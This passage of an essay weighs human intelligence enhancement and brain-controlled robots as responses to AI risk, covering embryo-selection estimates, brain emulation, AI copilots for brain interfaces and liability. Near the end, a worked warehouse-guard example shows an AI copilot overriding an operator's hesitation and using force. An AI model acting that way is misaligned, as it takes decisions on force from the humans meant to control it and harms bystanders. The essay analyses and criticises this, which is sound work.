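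Nobody has met such a person, so this is a guess. Isaac Newton was as gifted as any scientist in history and still spent decades on alchemy.

Many researchers would rather have AI do the alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve a problem the best human researchers cannot would already be dangerous, and that people could not tell whether its answer was right. They consider humans "pre-aligned" because a modestly enhanced person would have the same emotions and basic brain structure as everyone else.

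They are equally clear that the leading AI companies would have to shut down first. Even enhanced researchers much smarter than Einstein would probably fail under the time pressure of a race, and a shutdown would give them years or decades to work.

An example shows why the halt matters. Suppose that, at today's pace, alignment will take 30 more years and superintelligence 20. If enhancement doubled the speed of both, they would take 15 years and 10. Superintelligence would still come first, and it would come a decade sooner. For alignment to come first, enhancement would have to speed up alignment more than one and a half times as much as it sped up AI. If AI development is halted, any gain in alignment research helps.

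During those years, the halt would provide the protection, while enhancement would offer a way to end the halt safely or a reason to be patient. In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if smarter people were making rapid progress in science and medicine, there would be much less justification for rushing to build superhuman AI. That might persuade someone who wants AI mainly to cure diseases, but it would do less to persuade a company or an army that wants AI to get ahead of a rival.

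### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection, which does not change an embryo's DNA, is the only route parents can already pay for. During in vitro fertilization (IVF), doctors fertilize several eggs outside the body. A laboratory then reads the DNA of a few cells from each embryo and calculates a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants. The parents can choose the embryo with the highest score.

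Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated how much this could raise IQ. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so their variance is 15², or 225. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that common genetic variants account for about half of this variance, and that half of the genetic part differs between siblings. That leaves 225 × ½ × ½ = 56.25, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 7.5 points among one couple's embryos. The highest of ten random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean:

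expected gain = 1.54 × 7.5 ≈ 11.5 IQ points

*Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, explains that the published figure came from a simulation of 10 million couples. Returns diminish quickly as the number of embryos grows. By the same method, selecting the best of 100 embryos would add 18.8 points, and selecting the best of 1,000 would add about 24.

The estimate assumes a score that captures everything common variants contribute, and real scores capture much less. If a score explains a share R² of the variance in IQ, and works as well between siblings as between strangers, the gain from ten embryos is:

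expected gain = 1.54 × 15 × √(R² ÷ 2)

With R² at 0.5, this again gives 11.5. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* reports that an academic score explained 12 percent of the variance in general cognitive ability at age 25. Lin (2026), in *What do polygenic scores really predict?*, puts the best results for cognitive and educational outcomes at up to 18 percent, but points out that most studies compare unrelated people. Parents choosing an embryo are comparing siblings. A score can predict well among unrelated people partly by picking up family circumstances, which siblings share. UC Davis quotes the researcher Emily Merchant as saying that the latest score for years of education explains about 15 percent of the variance among unrelated white Americans and about 5 percent among siblings.

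In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev instead used sibling data, which implied that even an ideal score built from common variants would explain only 14 percent of the variance in IQ. Selecting among ten embryos with that score would add about 6 points. For comparison, one person's results on two tests a month apart differ by 8 points on average.

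Companies claim more than that. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* covers Herasight's 2025 launch of a predictor said to add 6 to 9 IQ points. In September 2026 its competitor Nucleus Genomics presented a model that explained about 19 percent of cognitive variation within families, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. Nucleus expects a difference of 14.3 points between the highest and lowest of ten embryos. The gain from choosing the highest embryo over an average one is half of that, about 7.2 points, which is close to what the formula gives.

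| Share of variance the score explains | Gain from 5 embryos | Gain from 10 embryos |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent (the published IQ score Gusev examined) | 2.8 points | 3.6 points |
| 12 percent (academic score for ability at age 25) | 4.3 points | 5.7 points |
| 14 percent (Gusev's ceiling) | 4.6 points | 6.1 points |
| 19 percent (Nucleus) | 5.4 points | 7.1 points |
| 50 percent (Shulman and Bostrom's assumption) | 8.7 points | 11.5 points |

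Nucleus's figure is above Gusev's ceiling. One possible reason is that older studies often used short, unreliable intelligence tests, which understate the influence of genes. But nobody has followed children chosen this way to adulthood, so every gain in the table is a prediction. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, which polices advertising for American industry, found that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify the embryo with the highest adult IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine had already concluded in December 2025 that polygenic screening lacked the evidence to be offered as a clinical service.

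Ten usable embryos is also optimistic. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, by the writer Gwern Branwen, gives a typical figure of about five, and the best of them may not survive storage or implant in the womb. With the best score available in 2016, Branwen estimated a gain of about 3 points from ten embryos, but only 0.4 to 0.7 points after accounting for the losses seen in two groups of real patients. *PEStimate*, an online calculator for disease screening, also allowed for failed implantation and showed that earlier models had overstated the benefits.

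Even a small gain in average IQ could make exceptional scores noticeably more common among selected children. If their average IQ were 107, with the usual spread, about 0.57 percent of them would score above 145, roughly four times the normal share. But if selected children were 1 percent of all children, the total number of people above 145 would rise by only about 3 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares hope for researchers more intelligent than the brightest people alive now, and almost none of these high scorers would be that intelligent.

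### Repeated selection and gene editing

Larger gains would require selection over several generations. In iterated embryo selection, scientists would pick the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat. Shulman and Bostrom thought the new eggs and sperm might mature within six months. They estimated that five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten would add less than 65 IQ points, which would be enough to take a child from average to the extreme upper end of the human range.

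According to *Iterated embryo selection*, an entry on an effective altruism forum, the main technical obstacle is making eggs and sperm from stem cells. Scientists at Oregon Health & Science University made human eggs from skin cells in 2025, but the resulting embryos had abnormal chromosomes. Shulman and Bostrom also warned of inbreeding. Avoiding it would require a large pool of donors or diverting some of the selection effort, and the children would be less closely related to the parents who raised them.

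The gains also may not keep adding up. Scores come from people whose variants have effects that mostly cancel out, and no living person has nearly all of the favorable ones. Some combinations might be harmful or add no further benefit.

Gene editing would change DNA directly. In principle it could go further than selection, because it can introduce variants that neither parent has. According to Branwen's comparison, however, each edit adds little, editing can damage cells, and researchers usually don't know which variant in a stretch of DNA causes the effect. Selection works without this knowledge, because a nearby variant with no effect on the trait can predict it almost as well as the causal one, but editing that nearby variant would not change the trait. If one well-chosen edit added 0.2 IQ points, gaining 30 points would take 150 edits. The first known children from edited embryos, born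 in China in 2018, had changes to one gene, and the edits differed between cells.

Editing adults would avoid the wait for a child to grow up. In a 2023 analysis included in the reading list on Yudkowsky and Soares' site, Denecke and Korpan argue that an adult might be able to raise their intelligence significantly by editing their own brain. The edits would have to reach a large share of the brain's billions of neurons. Many of the relevant genes may also have their effect while the brain is forming, in which case changing them at 40 would be too late. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia corrected a genetic error in a baby's liver cells with a treatment made for that child, but the liver is a much easier target than the brain, and they had only one error to fix.

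### Adding brain tissue grown in a laboratory

Brain organoids are small clusters of brain tissue grown from stem cells. Kitamura's model of consent limits what a person with an implant can authorize. This limit doesn't apply to organoids because, in the model, thinking done by added brain tissue counts as the user's own. However, a larger organoid is more likely to disturb the user's sense of self. Kitamura favors combining an implant with an organoid because the implant does part of the work, so the organoid can be smaller for the same total capacity.

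These conclusions depend on Kitamura's untested assumption that tissue counts as part of the user and a machine does not. A cluster of neurons with its own history in a dish might be no more a part of the user than a chip is. Kitamura also prefers adding tissue over replacing parts of the brain, because the skull limits how much a replacement could hold. But tissue outside the skull would need a connection to the brain, and how much that connection could carry would again be a problem.

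Experiments have been much more modest. In 2022 Sergiu Pașca's group at Stanford University reported transplanting human organoids into the brains of newborn rats. The tissue grew, responded when the researchers moved the rats' whiskers, and could influence the animals' behavior. The researchers aimed to study human brain disorders and did not estimate how much intelligence a person might gain.

### Emulating a brain

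To emulate a brain, scientists would cut a preserved brain into extremely thin slices, photograph them with electron microscopes, and use software to trace every neuron and connection. They would then need to work out how each part behaves and run the whole system on a computer.

By the end of 2025, the largest brain anyone had mapped completely in this way was a fruit fly's. The FlyWire consortium's 2024 map contains 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. A human brain has around 86 billion neurons, over 600,000 times as many. Researchers had also mapped a cubic millimeter of a mouse's visual cortex, which contained more connections than the entire fly brain but was only a small part of the mouse's brain.

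The first complete map of a nervous system, published in 1986, covered the 302 neurons of a tiny worm. It took another 38 years to map a fly's brain, and over that time the number of neurons mapped doubled about nine times, or roughly once every four years. Reaching the human brain would take about 19 more doublings, or another 80 years at that average pace. Progress has been much faster recently, largely because AI now does most of the tracing, so a complete human map could come far sooner.

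A map of a brain's wiring is not enough to emulate it. Decades after the worm's wiring was known, scientists had no model that reproduced everything the worm does, partly because the map does not show how strong each connection is or how it changes with experience. Simulations can be much bigger than maps if they don't have to match a particular brain. In 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a mouse's whole cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion connections. They built the simulation from general data about mouse brains, so it has no individual mouse's memories or habits.

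A working human emulation would be very useful for alignment research. Its operators could run many copies of a good researcher, perhaps faster than the original, and accurate copies would start with that person's values. One danger is that the operators could copy an AI developer or a loyal soldier instead. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also warned that partial knowledge of how brains work might let someone build a brain-like AI before anyone completed an emulation. Such an AI could have human-like abilities without human values.

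### A generation of delay

An embryo chosen in December 2026 would be born around September 2027 and could finish a doctorate around 2052. A commenter on *New cause area*, a forum post that proposes funding human enhancement, estimates a similar wait of 20 to 25 years and concludes that the argument is much weaker if AI arrives sooner. Iterated selection would take longer. Branwen expected it to need more than ten years of development, and adding two and a half years for five rounds and 25 for childhood and education gives the mid-2060s at the earliest. AI will change much sooner than that unless somebody stops it.

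Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification and wrote the post, agrees that a pause comes first. In a reply in *New cause area*, he argues that people will still eventually need a way out, and that having one in 40 years instead of 50 would reduce existential risk by perhaps a percentage point, even if AI is likely within 15 years.

This is plausible under some assumptions. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a dangerous superintelligence arrives in any 15-year period. The chance of avoiding one is then about 16 percent over 40 years and 10 percent over 50, so finishing in 40 years instead of 50 would help in about 6 percent of cases. If enhancement had a one-in-six chance of averting the danger, the benefit would be about one percentage point. If the 50 percent chance applied to every five years instead, the benefit would be only about a twentieth of a point.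 The value of starting now therefore depends heavily on whether a pause is likely.

Supporters also point to how few people work on enhancement. *FAQ*, a set of answers to the objection that AI is coming too soon, asks whether a reader would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the third working to accelerate enhancement. An extra person probably makes more difference in a tiny field, but the only route available now offers a few IQ points after 25 years, and the routes that might help adults sooner have no demonstrated gain.

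### Whether smarter people would make the world safer

In a 2008 paper, *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement*, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that raising intelligence without improving morality could be disastrous. Scientific progress makes weapons of mass destruction easier to produce, so smaller groups can cause greater harm, and cognitive enhancement would speed this up. Even if nearly everyone is decent, a rare exception could cause a disaster.

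Suppose one person in a million would kill everyone if they could. If 1,000 people have the ability, the chance that at least one would use it is about 0.1 percent. If new knowledge gives the ability to a million people, the chance is 63 percent. A moral enhancement that cut the number of would-be killers by nine-tenths would still leave a chance of nearly 10 percent.

Persson and Savulescu concluded that research into cognitive enhancement must come with research into moral enhancement, meaning biomedical or genetic ways to strengthen dispositions such as altruism and a sense of justice. They thought moral enhancement was possible in principle but probably a long way off. They accepted that there were also reasons for cognitive enhancement, and did not try to decide whether these outweighed the reasons against it. The arithmetic suggests a further problem, because moral enhancement would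 have to reach the people least likely to volunteer for it.

AI might improve moral decisions sooner than biology does. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) discusses proposals for AI moral advisors, including one by Savulescu and Hannah Maslen. Such an advisor might warn its user that tiredness was affecting their judgment, or work out what their stated values imply in a difficult case. Another version would only ask questions, as Socrates did. Erler and Müller distinguish a true enhancement, which changes how a person functions, from a tool like a calculator, which does the task for them. An advisor that gives warnings or works out answers could leave its user no more thoughtful than before once it was turned off.

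In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen collects reasons why enhancing human intelligence might increase the danger from AI, even if no AI developer is malicious. He assumes that enhancement would be open to everyone, so it would benefit people who build AI as well as people who try to make it safe. Very intelligent people may be drawn to AI research because it is technical and ambitious and offers money and status. Extra intelligence could speed up original theoretical work on AI more than most activities, because that work depends heavily on difficult ideas. Theoretical work is also the hardest kind of AI research to regulate, since it doesn't need a huge data center.

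Enhancement might help regulation much less. Regulation depends on explaining the danger, negotiating and giving officials time to change their minds, and most of the people involved would be unenhanced adults. AI researchers could then get better at avoiding the rules faster than governments get better at enforcing them. Even the prospect of enhanced rivals might make AI companies hurry.

Benson-Tilsen still thinks enhancement would probably reduce the risk. The companion essay, *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), starts from his long-held view that more human brainpower is good for humanity. Bostrom gave a more specific reason in *Superintelligence*, arguing that engineers can improve an AI's abilities by trial and error but have to control a superintelligence correctly in advance, which takes foresight. Greater intelligence might therefore help with control more than with building the AI.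 This conflicts with Benson-Tilsen's concern about theoretical research, which also depends on insight, and there is no measurement that would show which effect is larger.

Another reply is to develop protective uses first, an approach Bostrom called differential technological development. In biology, enhanced scientists would work on vaccines and ways to detect new diseases before anything that made pathogens easier to create. In AI, they would work on alignment while a halt stopped everyone from building more capable systems. This answers much of Persson and Savulescu's objection if people can enforce this order. But someone has to decide which research is protective, and a method for predicting which viruses will spread could help an attacker as well as a vaccine maker.

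Yudkowsky and Soares would also choose whom to enhance. They want to select people who are already visibly altruistic, increase their intelligence slowly, and build a well-designed institution around the work. They admit that fears of a power grab are reasonable. Benson-Tilsen considers restricting access largely unworkable and ethically troubling, especially for a reproductive technology. D'Agostino (2026) observes in *Optimized Offspring* that some families are already buying a potential genetic advantage that others cannot buy.

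The two plans suit different technologies. An institution could examine an adult's track record before offering gene editing or emulation, but an embryo has no track record, and the person it becomes may prefer to become a musician or join an AI company.

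## Robotic bodies driven by human brains

A robotic body would change what people can physically do and where they can do it, whereas drugs, genes and emulations would change how well they think. Musk has an interest in both the brain interface and the body, because he also runs Tesla, which is developing a humanoid robot called Optimus.

People use the phrase "brain-controlled robot" for four very different arrangements. A paralyzed person may steer a robotic arm directly, or share control of it with an AI that infers what they are trying to do. An operator may control a whole humanoid from a distance, seeing through its cameras and perhaps feeling what it touches. Or a computer inside the robot may run a copy of somebody's mind, without a living operator.

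### Steering an arm directly

When the user of a robotic arm tries to reach for something, the decoder turns the attempt into a direction and a speed, and motors move the arm. The user watches and tries to correct the arm if it goes off course. In *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation* (2015), an experiment with two paralyzed people, the software counted one participant's neural pulses and updated the arm's instructions about 33 times a second.

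With direct control, the user decides where the robot's hand goes, how fast it moves and when it stops. Users don't control the individual joints, since they don't think about the angle of the robot's elbow. In the 2015 experiment, software kept the elbow out of the way and made the arm yield when it touched something.

Neuralink tests robotic arms in a separate study, *CONVOY*, which has three participants. Alex, the second person to receive the company's implant, was the first to operate an arm, according to Barrow Neurological Institute's *Barrow Patient Begins to Reclaim Independence With Neuralink Robotic Arm*. Nick Wray, whose cursor score was the highest in ElonX's table, used the arm over three eight-hour days. The Dallas Express reports that he picked up a cup and drank from it, put on a hat, microwaved food and opened a refrigerator. These accounts show that the arm can do useful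 things in a kitchen, but not how often it failed, which matters to someone who would have to rely on it alone.

Brain signals also drift as a person learns, so a decoder that works one week may work badly the next. UCSF Health's *How a Paralyzed Man Moved a Robotic Arm Using a Brain-Computer Interface* describes an AI model that accounts for this drift. A paralyzed man used it to move blocks and take a cup from a cabinet, and months later the system needed only a 15-minute tune-up. The AI decodes the man's commands more accurately, but he still chooses the movements.

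### Sharing control with an AI copilot

Directly controlling a robot through a complicated task requires frequent commands and puts the user under considerable mental pressure, according to *Humanoid Robot Walking in Maze Controlled by SSVEP-BCI*, a study in which people used EEG to walk a small robot through a maze. A fully autonomous robot would remove that pressure, but Pascher, Kronhardt and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exploring AI-enhanced Shared Control for an Assistive Robotic Arm* that it would work against the desire of people who use assistive arms to stay in control.

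Shared control is the compromise, and it comes in degrees. *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* places systems that only pass sensor information to the user at the lowest level and semiautonomous machines at the highest. Only 18 of the papers it covers, or 27 percent, discussed shared control explicitly. Many devices in the other papers also took a general command from the brain and used their own sensors to carry it out, so an AI or simpler software often makes decisions in systems that people call brain-controlled.

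The best-known recent test comes from Jonathan Kao's laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes four participants, three without motor impairments and one paralyzed from the waist down. Each wore an EEG cap, which requires no surgery. Their tasks were to move a cursor to eight targets, holding it on each for at least half a second, and to make a robotic arm move four blocks to designated places on a table.

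The AI copilot had to infer the user's intent from an unreliable signal. According to Carle Illinois College of Medicine's *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis*, it combined the decoder's current output with the recent history of the user's control, the dynamics of the task, and information about the surroundings, such as video of the arm. It did not track the user's eyes.

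All four participants finished both tasks significantly faster with the AI copilot. The paralyzed man did almost four times better on the cursor task when he used it. He moved the four blocks in about six and a half minutes with the copilot and could not complete that task without it.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer who was not involved in the study, calls it a preliminary proof of concept. It tested one patient on tasks that did not imitate daily life. The patient presumably still had the use of his hands, so the result may not carry over to people with ALS or a high spinal injury, who need a robotic arm most.

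Fernández also thinks that the AI helps "without taking control away from the user". That depends on what counts as control. Suppose the user had to pick one of four blocks and then one of four places for it. Each move would take 4 bits of information, so the task's four moves would take only 16 bits over six and a half minutes, or about 0.04 bits per second. A person could supply that little information and still get exactly the arrangement they wanted. Researchers could find out how much a participant contributes by replacing the person's signal with a random one and seeing how far the copilot gets.

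With a copilot, the person gives up control at an earlier stage. They no longer choose the exact path, and if the AI guesses wrong, they may not choose the goal either. In the 2015 experiment, software also took over part of the decision to let go of an object. When assistance was on, the robotic hand kept squeezing until the user's release signal passed a set threshold. This is sensible for a cup, which would otherwise fall whenever the signal flickered, but it means that software determined how strong the user's signal had to be.

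### Operating a humanoid from a distance

Xinhua's *Mind-machine tech leaps from lab to life, powering up future industry* (2025) reports that a 28-year-old man in Shanghai, paralyzed for eight years, received a Chinese brain implant in late October 2025. He could control a cursor five days after starting to train, and smart-home systems and humanoid robots by day 17. The implant is apparently the one developed by the company NeuroXess that Xu describes in *China completes first clinical case of fully implanted, battery-powered brain-computer interface*. Xinhua's *Chinese researchers achieve progress in clinical trial of brain-computer interface* (2026) describes a separate trial by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, in which a man with paralysis in all four limbs steered a wheelchair through his neighborhood and sent a robotic dog to fetch a food delivery.

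Neuralink is moving in the same direction. Tesla North's *Neuralink Summer 2025 Update* (2025) describes an event where the company showed Alex moving an Optimus robot's hand with his neural signals. Musk spoke there of replacing limbs with robotic ones and controlling an Optimus's full body. Danish Hussain, Neuralink's head of surgery, wrote that training with Optimus "will happen very soon", but Futurism was skeptical and noted that he gave no details. By July 2026, Jin's *Neuralink + Optimus = кибер-тело за $60 000* (2026) had reported Musk's idea of a combined "cyber-body" for $60,000.

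A walking robot has to balance itself while its operator decides where it goes and what it does there, so the phrase "full-body control" is misleading. If the robot's center of mass is one meter above the ground, a small lean grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 0.32 seconds. A person takes roughly a quarter of a second to react to something they see, and the decoder and network add more delay, so an operator could not keep the robot upright.

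The telecommunications company China Mobile has built a brain-controlled robot system, which it showed with Tianjin University in August 2026. Xinhuanet's *脑控机器人正在走进现实* (2026), an article that the company supplied, explains that the user conveys a goal through the brain interface and the robot works out how to achieve it. In one method, the user looks at one of several options that flicker at different rates. Their visual cortex responds at the same rate as that option, and an EEG cap detects the response. The software turns the choice into a task, checks it with the user, and passes it to the robot, which locates objects, plans the steps and reports its progress. A wheeled robot with an arm handles jobs such as fetching medicine, and a robot dog makes deliveries between rooms. The article gives no success rates.

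A user who chooses from flickering options can select only the actions that the designers included. This is a mild limit in a home, where someone can add "bring the blanket" later. It would matter more if a robot's menu offered "restrain" and "ignore" but not "talk to him first".

For the operator to feel what the robot touches, a device would also have to stimulate the brain, which carries risks. In 2021, Flesher and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh reported that a paralyzed man grasped and moved objects faster with a robotic hand when electrodes in his brain gave him a sense of touch. His median time fell from 20.9 seconds to 10.2.

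| | Arm under direct control | Arm with an AI copilot | Humanoid at a distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Move the hand left, close the fingers | Put that block over there | Go to the kitchen and fetch a cup |
| Decoding | Direction and speed, many times a second | A rough and often mistaken direction | A task, or a direction to walk |
| AI correction | Little beyond smoothing and safety | Guesses the goal and improves the path | Plans the steps, avoids obstacles, keeps balance |
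| Movement | Follows the decoded path | Combines the user's commands with the AI's | Mostly the robot's own |
| Feedback | The user watches the arm | The user watches the arm | Video, status reports and possibly touch |
| Where the person stops deciding | At the individual joints | At the path, and sometimes at the goal | Once the robot has its task |

### Running a copied mind in a robot

When asked at Tesla's November 2025 shareholder meeting what Optimus might eventually do, Musk said a Neuralink device might one day capture an "approximate snapshot" of a person's mind, which people could upload to an Optimus body. He said the copy would be "pretty close" but not exact. Alleyne (2025), in *Elon Musk Says Human Consciousness Could Live Inside Robots Within 20 Years*, quotes his estimate as "probably less than 20 years".

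Maruccia's *Transhumanism "bullshit" is hindering legit neurotech research, experts warn* reports that Michael Hendricks, a neurobiologist at McGill University, and Marcello Ienca, a neuroethicist at the Technical University of Munich, consider it impossible to upload memories into a robotic body. "Biology doesn't work like a computer," Hendricks said. The Guardian article behind that report, reproduced by the French teaching site Cahier de Prépa, says more cautiously that they consider such technologies "probably impossible, at least in the foreseeable future". The Center for Genetics and Society quotes Hendricks as saying that Neuralink does legitimate work for neuroscience, but that Musk then "starts talking about telepathy and stuff".

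In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says she thinks transferring consciousness could be possible. Her colleague Alan Jasanoff finds it hard to imagine now but adds "never say never". The article also reports researchers' estimate that a complete wiring map of a mouse's brain is 10 to 15 years away, so at least half of Musk's 20 years would pass before anyone had mapped a human brain.

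The proposed instrument is a bigger problem for Musk's version than the date is. If each of its 1,024 channels recorded one neuron, the N1 would record about one neuron in 84 million, and even the planned 25,000 channels would record only one in 3.4 million. A real snapshot of the brain would need another recording method, probably the slicing and scanning that emulation requires.

It is easier to imagine developers making a much cruder copy by training a model on a person's messages, recordings and perhaps some brain data until it talked and behaved like them. Catherine Liang, a doctoral student at MIT, calls this a "digital descendant" in the McGovern article. Jeffrey Brown, another MIT student, warns that people could give up their health or agency to build a model that isn't really them.

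The safety concern is that the original person has no say in what the robot does once it is running, whether or not a perfect copy would be the same person. An approximate copy would be a new agent whose values resemble the original's to an unknown degree, and its body would be strong enough to hurt someone. Developers would have to test it like any other AI rather than assume it was safe because the original person was kind.

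### Why a body makes the risks worse

The user of a speech implant can correct a wrong word, but a robot that acts on a misread command may break someone's wrist. If an operator gave 2,000 commands a day, a system that read 99 percent of them correctly would still misread 20. An AI that checked commands against the robot's surroundings would catch many of these errors, which is a good reason to use one, although it would also make mistakes of its own.

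*Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* (Zou, Gamez and colleagues, 2025) describes a paralyzed man in California who used his brain implant to drive a Ford Mustang Mach-E in Michigan. One of the researchers was Tyson Aflalo, now a cofounder of Merge Labs. The man controlled the car's speed and steering as he would a cursor, on a closed test site and through an obstacle course. The final version of the system added a mental "click" for a full stop, and with it he performed as well as people without paralysis when driving in simulated town traffic. This is a wonderful result for him, but the car weighs about two tons, and at 50 kilometers an hour a delay of 0.3 seconds means it travels more than four meters before it begins to respond.

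A brain link could also act before its user has finished deciding. The brain activity leading up to a voluntary movement begins around a second before the movement. Schultze-Kraft and colleagues showed in 2016 that people could still cancel a movement after this activity had begun, until about 0.2 seconds before they moved. An interface designed for speed might respond to the early signal and remove the chance to cancel, which a slower interface would preserve.

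Keeping the operator out of danger could make the use of force more or less likely. In 2016 police in Dallas used a remote-controlled robot carrying an explosive to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead. No officer had to approach him, and operators who are safe might come to use force more readily. But police often shoot because they fear for their lives. Someone sitting in an office can wait to see whether a man is pulling out a gun or a phone, and the worst outcome of waiting may be a damaged robot. Which effect is stronger probably depends on what an organization trains and pays its operators to do.

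One operator could also run many bodies, but the time each decision takes limits how many. Suppose each robot needs a human decision every ten minutes on average, and a careful decision takes 30 seconds. One person could then supervise at most 20 robots, with no time to rest. With 100 robots, they would have six seconds for each decision. Delays would begin with far fewer than 20 robots, because requests can overlap. With only ten, there is about a 36 percent chance that another robot will ask for help while the operator is busy with the first. A company that wanted more robots per operator would have to let the AI handle more of the decisions.

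The same flaw may exist in every robot of a given model. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several robot dogs and humanoids made by the Chinese company Unitree. Anyone in Bluetooth range could take complete control of a robot, and an infected robot could pass the attack to others nearby. A hijacked robot would endanger the people beside it but not its operator.

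### Who is responsible for a shared action

When a merged system injures someone, the cause may lie in the operator's intention, the decoder, the AI, the robot or the network. The operator's employer and up to four or five companies might be involved, and each could blame another.

Bystanders often can't tell who is controlling a robot, even when there is no brain interface. Fortune (2025) describes a demonstration at which one of Tesla's Optimus robots fell over, raising doubts about whether it was acting by itself or had a remote operator. Tesla has trained its robots using workers in motion-capture suits and virtual reality headsets. Musk has insisted that AI controlled the robot in other displays, including one at a film premiere. If a robot injured someone, knowing whether it had a human operator would help determine whom to sue.

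Self-driving cars give an idea of who might be blamed. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Uber disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash, because they take the blame for a system they only partly control.

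The driver was inattentive, so was not purely a scapegoat. An operator with a brain interface could be in a worse position, because they might not know whether they had intended the robot's movement. A joystick leaves a record of where the operator pushed it, whereas a decoder leaves only an estimate of what the operator wanted, which the AI may have altered before the robot moved.

### What a human operator could protect

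The case for merging with robots is that they are coming anyway. If they are to do much of the world's physical work and some of its fighting, it seems safer for a person who can refuse orders to control each one. Soldiers and police officers sometimes disobey cruel orders, which limits what a ruler can do. Human operators would preserve some of this limit, which autonomous robots would remove. Musk has described Optimus as an "enormous robot army" that he wants to control (Electrek, 2025). Thousands of operators who could refuse orders would be a real check on anyone who owned such an army.

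This protection depends on the number of operators. If each operator had a 10 percent chance of refusing an unlawful order, independently of the others, the chance that nobody refused would be about 59 percent with five operators and 0.003 percent with 100. Real refusals aren't independent, since people follow one another's example and an owner can hire obedient people. But a thousand robots would clearly be easier to misuse with five operators than with a thousand, and owners have a reason to use fewer operators because they save money when each person runs many bodies.

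Operators may also help to replace themselves. In July 2026 the Chinese company BrainCo demonstrated robots that people control with an EEG headset (TechNode, *BrainCo demos thought-controlled robots at WAIC 2026*, 2026). InternetUA's *Роботом тепер можна керувати силою думки* (2026) describes an arm gripping a cup and an apple, and a platform that also works with humanoids, robot dogs and industrial arms. The developers think the platform's main value is the data it collects on how people act in the physical world, which they can use to train robots. The better that training works, the less a robot needs its operator. China Mobile's design would make the replacement simple, because it separates the layer that chooses a task from the layers that carry it out, so software could take over the choosing without any change to the robot's body.

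Human command does not require a brain interface either. Bomb-disposal crews use joysticks, and Tesla's workers used headsets and suits. A brain interface may be the only way for someone who cannot move or speak to work as an operator, which is a strong argument for developing one. For everybody else, it offers at most a little more speed, and its signal is harder to read and to check afterward.

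### A security robot and a hesitant operator

Musk's suggestion that an Optimus robot could replace prison for some people makes a good test case. Molla's *The wildest stuff Elon Musk said at Tesla's shareholder meeting* quotes him as saying that a person who had committed a crime might get a free Optimus to "follow you around and stop you from doing crime." The Independent took this to mean a roaming security camera that would deter people. But a robot that has to stop a crime will sometimes need to use force, and Musk did not mention a human operator. A supporter of merging could reasonably say that adding one would improve the plan.

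Suppose, then, that a robot guards a warehouse at night and its operator is in another city, wearing an EEG headset. The robot meets a man who reaches into his bag. The AI has learned that operators in similar scenes chose to restrain the person nine times out of ten, so it starts with odds of 9 to 1 that this operator wants the same. The operator wants to wait. The headset reads "wait", and it is right 80 percent of the time. A copilot that combined the two would calculate:

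odds that the operator wants force = 9 × (0.2 ÷ 0.8) = 2.25

That is a probability of 69 percent, so the robot grabs the man. If the operator hesitated and gave no clear signal, the probability would stay at 90 percent. The AI overrules a human here, though nobody programmed it to, because it uses the context to correct a noisy signal. The same correction makes a copilot helpful with blocks on a table. If the operator pressed a "wait" button that was right 99.9 percent of the time, the probability would fall below 1 percent.

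Whether an AI should override an operator who hesitates to use force depends on how rare attackers are. If 100 of 100,000 encounters involve someone about to attack, an AI that recognizes 99 percent of attackers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would flag 99 attackers and 999 innocent people. If operators approve force against nine in ten of the flagged attackers and one in ten of the flagged innocent people, the robots would restrain about 89 attackers and 100 innocent people. If the AI overrides every hesitation, the robots would restrain everyone flagged, which would stop ten more attacks but restrain about 900 more innocent people.

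These numbers are invented, and the override would do better if attackers were common or operators were poor judges. Under ordinary conditions, though, the human operator protects people in this example, almost entirely by being able to withhold force. A copilot that acts when the operator hesitates removes that power, yet the operator can still be blamed for the result.

A better rule would let the AI stop or withdraw on its own but begin to use force only after a clear command through a reliable channel. The drawback is that the robot would stand still if its operator froze while the man attacked a coworker. A grip that persists until a release signal passes a threshold, like the one in the 2015 experiment, would also keep hurting a person whose operator was trying weakly to let go. When holding a human wrist, the robot should therefore loosen its grip unless the operator keeps confirming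 it. A warehouse owner could probably accept these delays, but an army whose enemy used no such rule would find that much harder.

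## Whether the merged person is still the same person, and in charge

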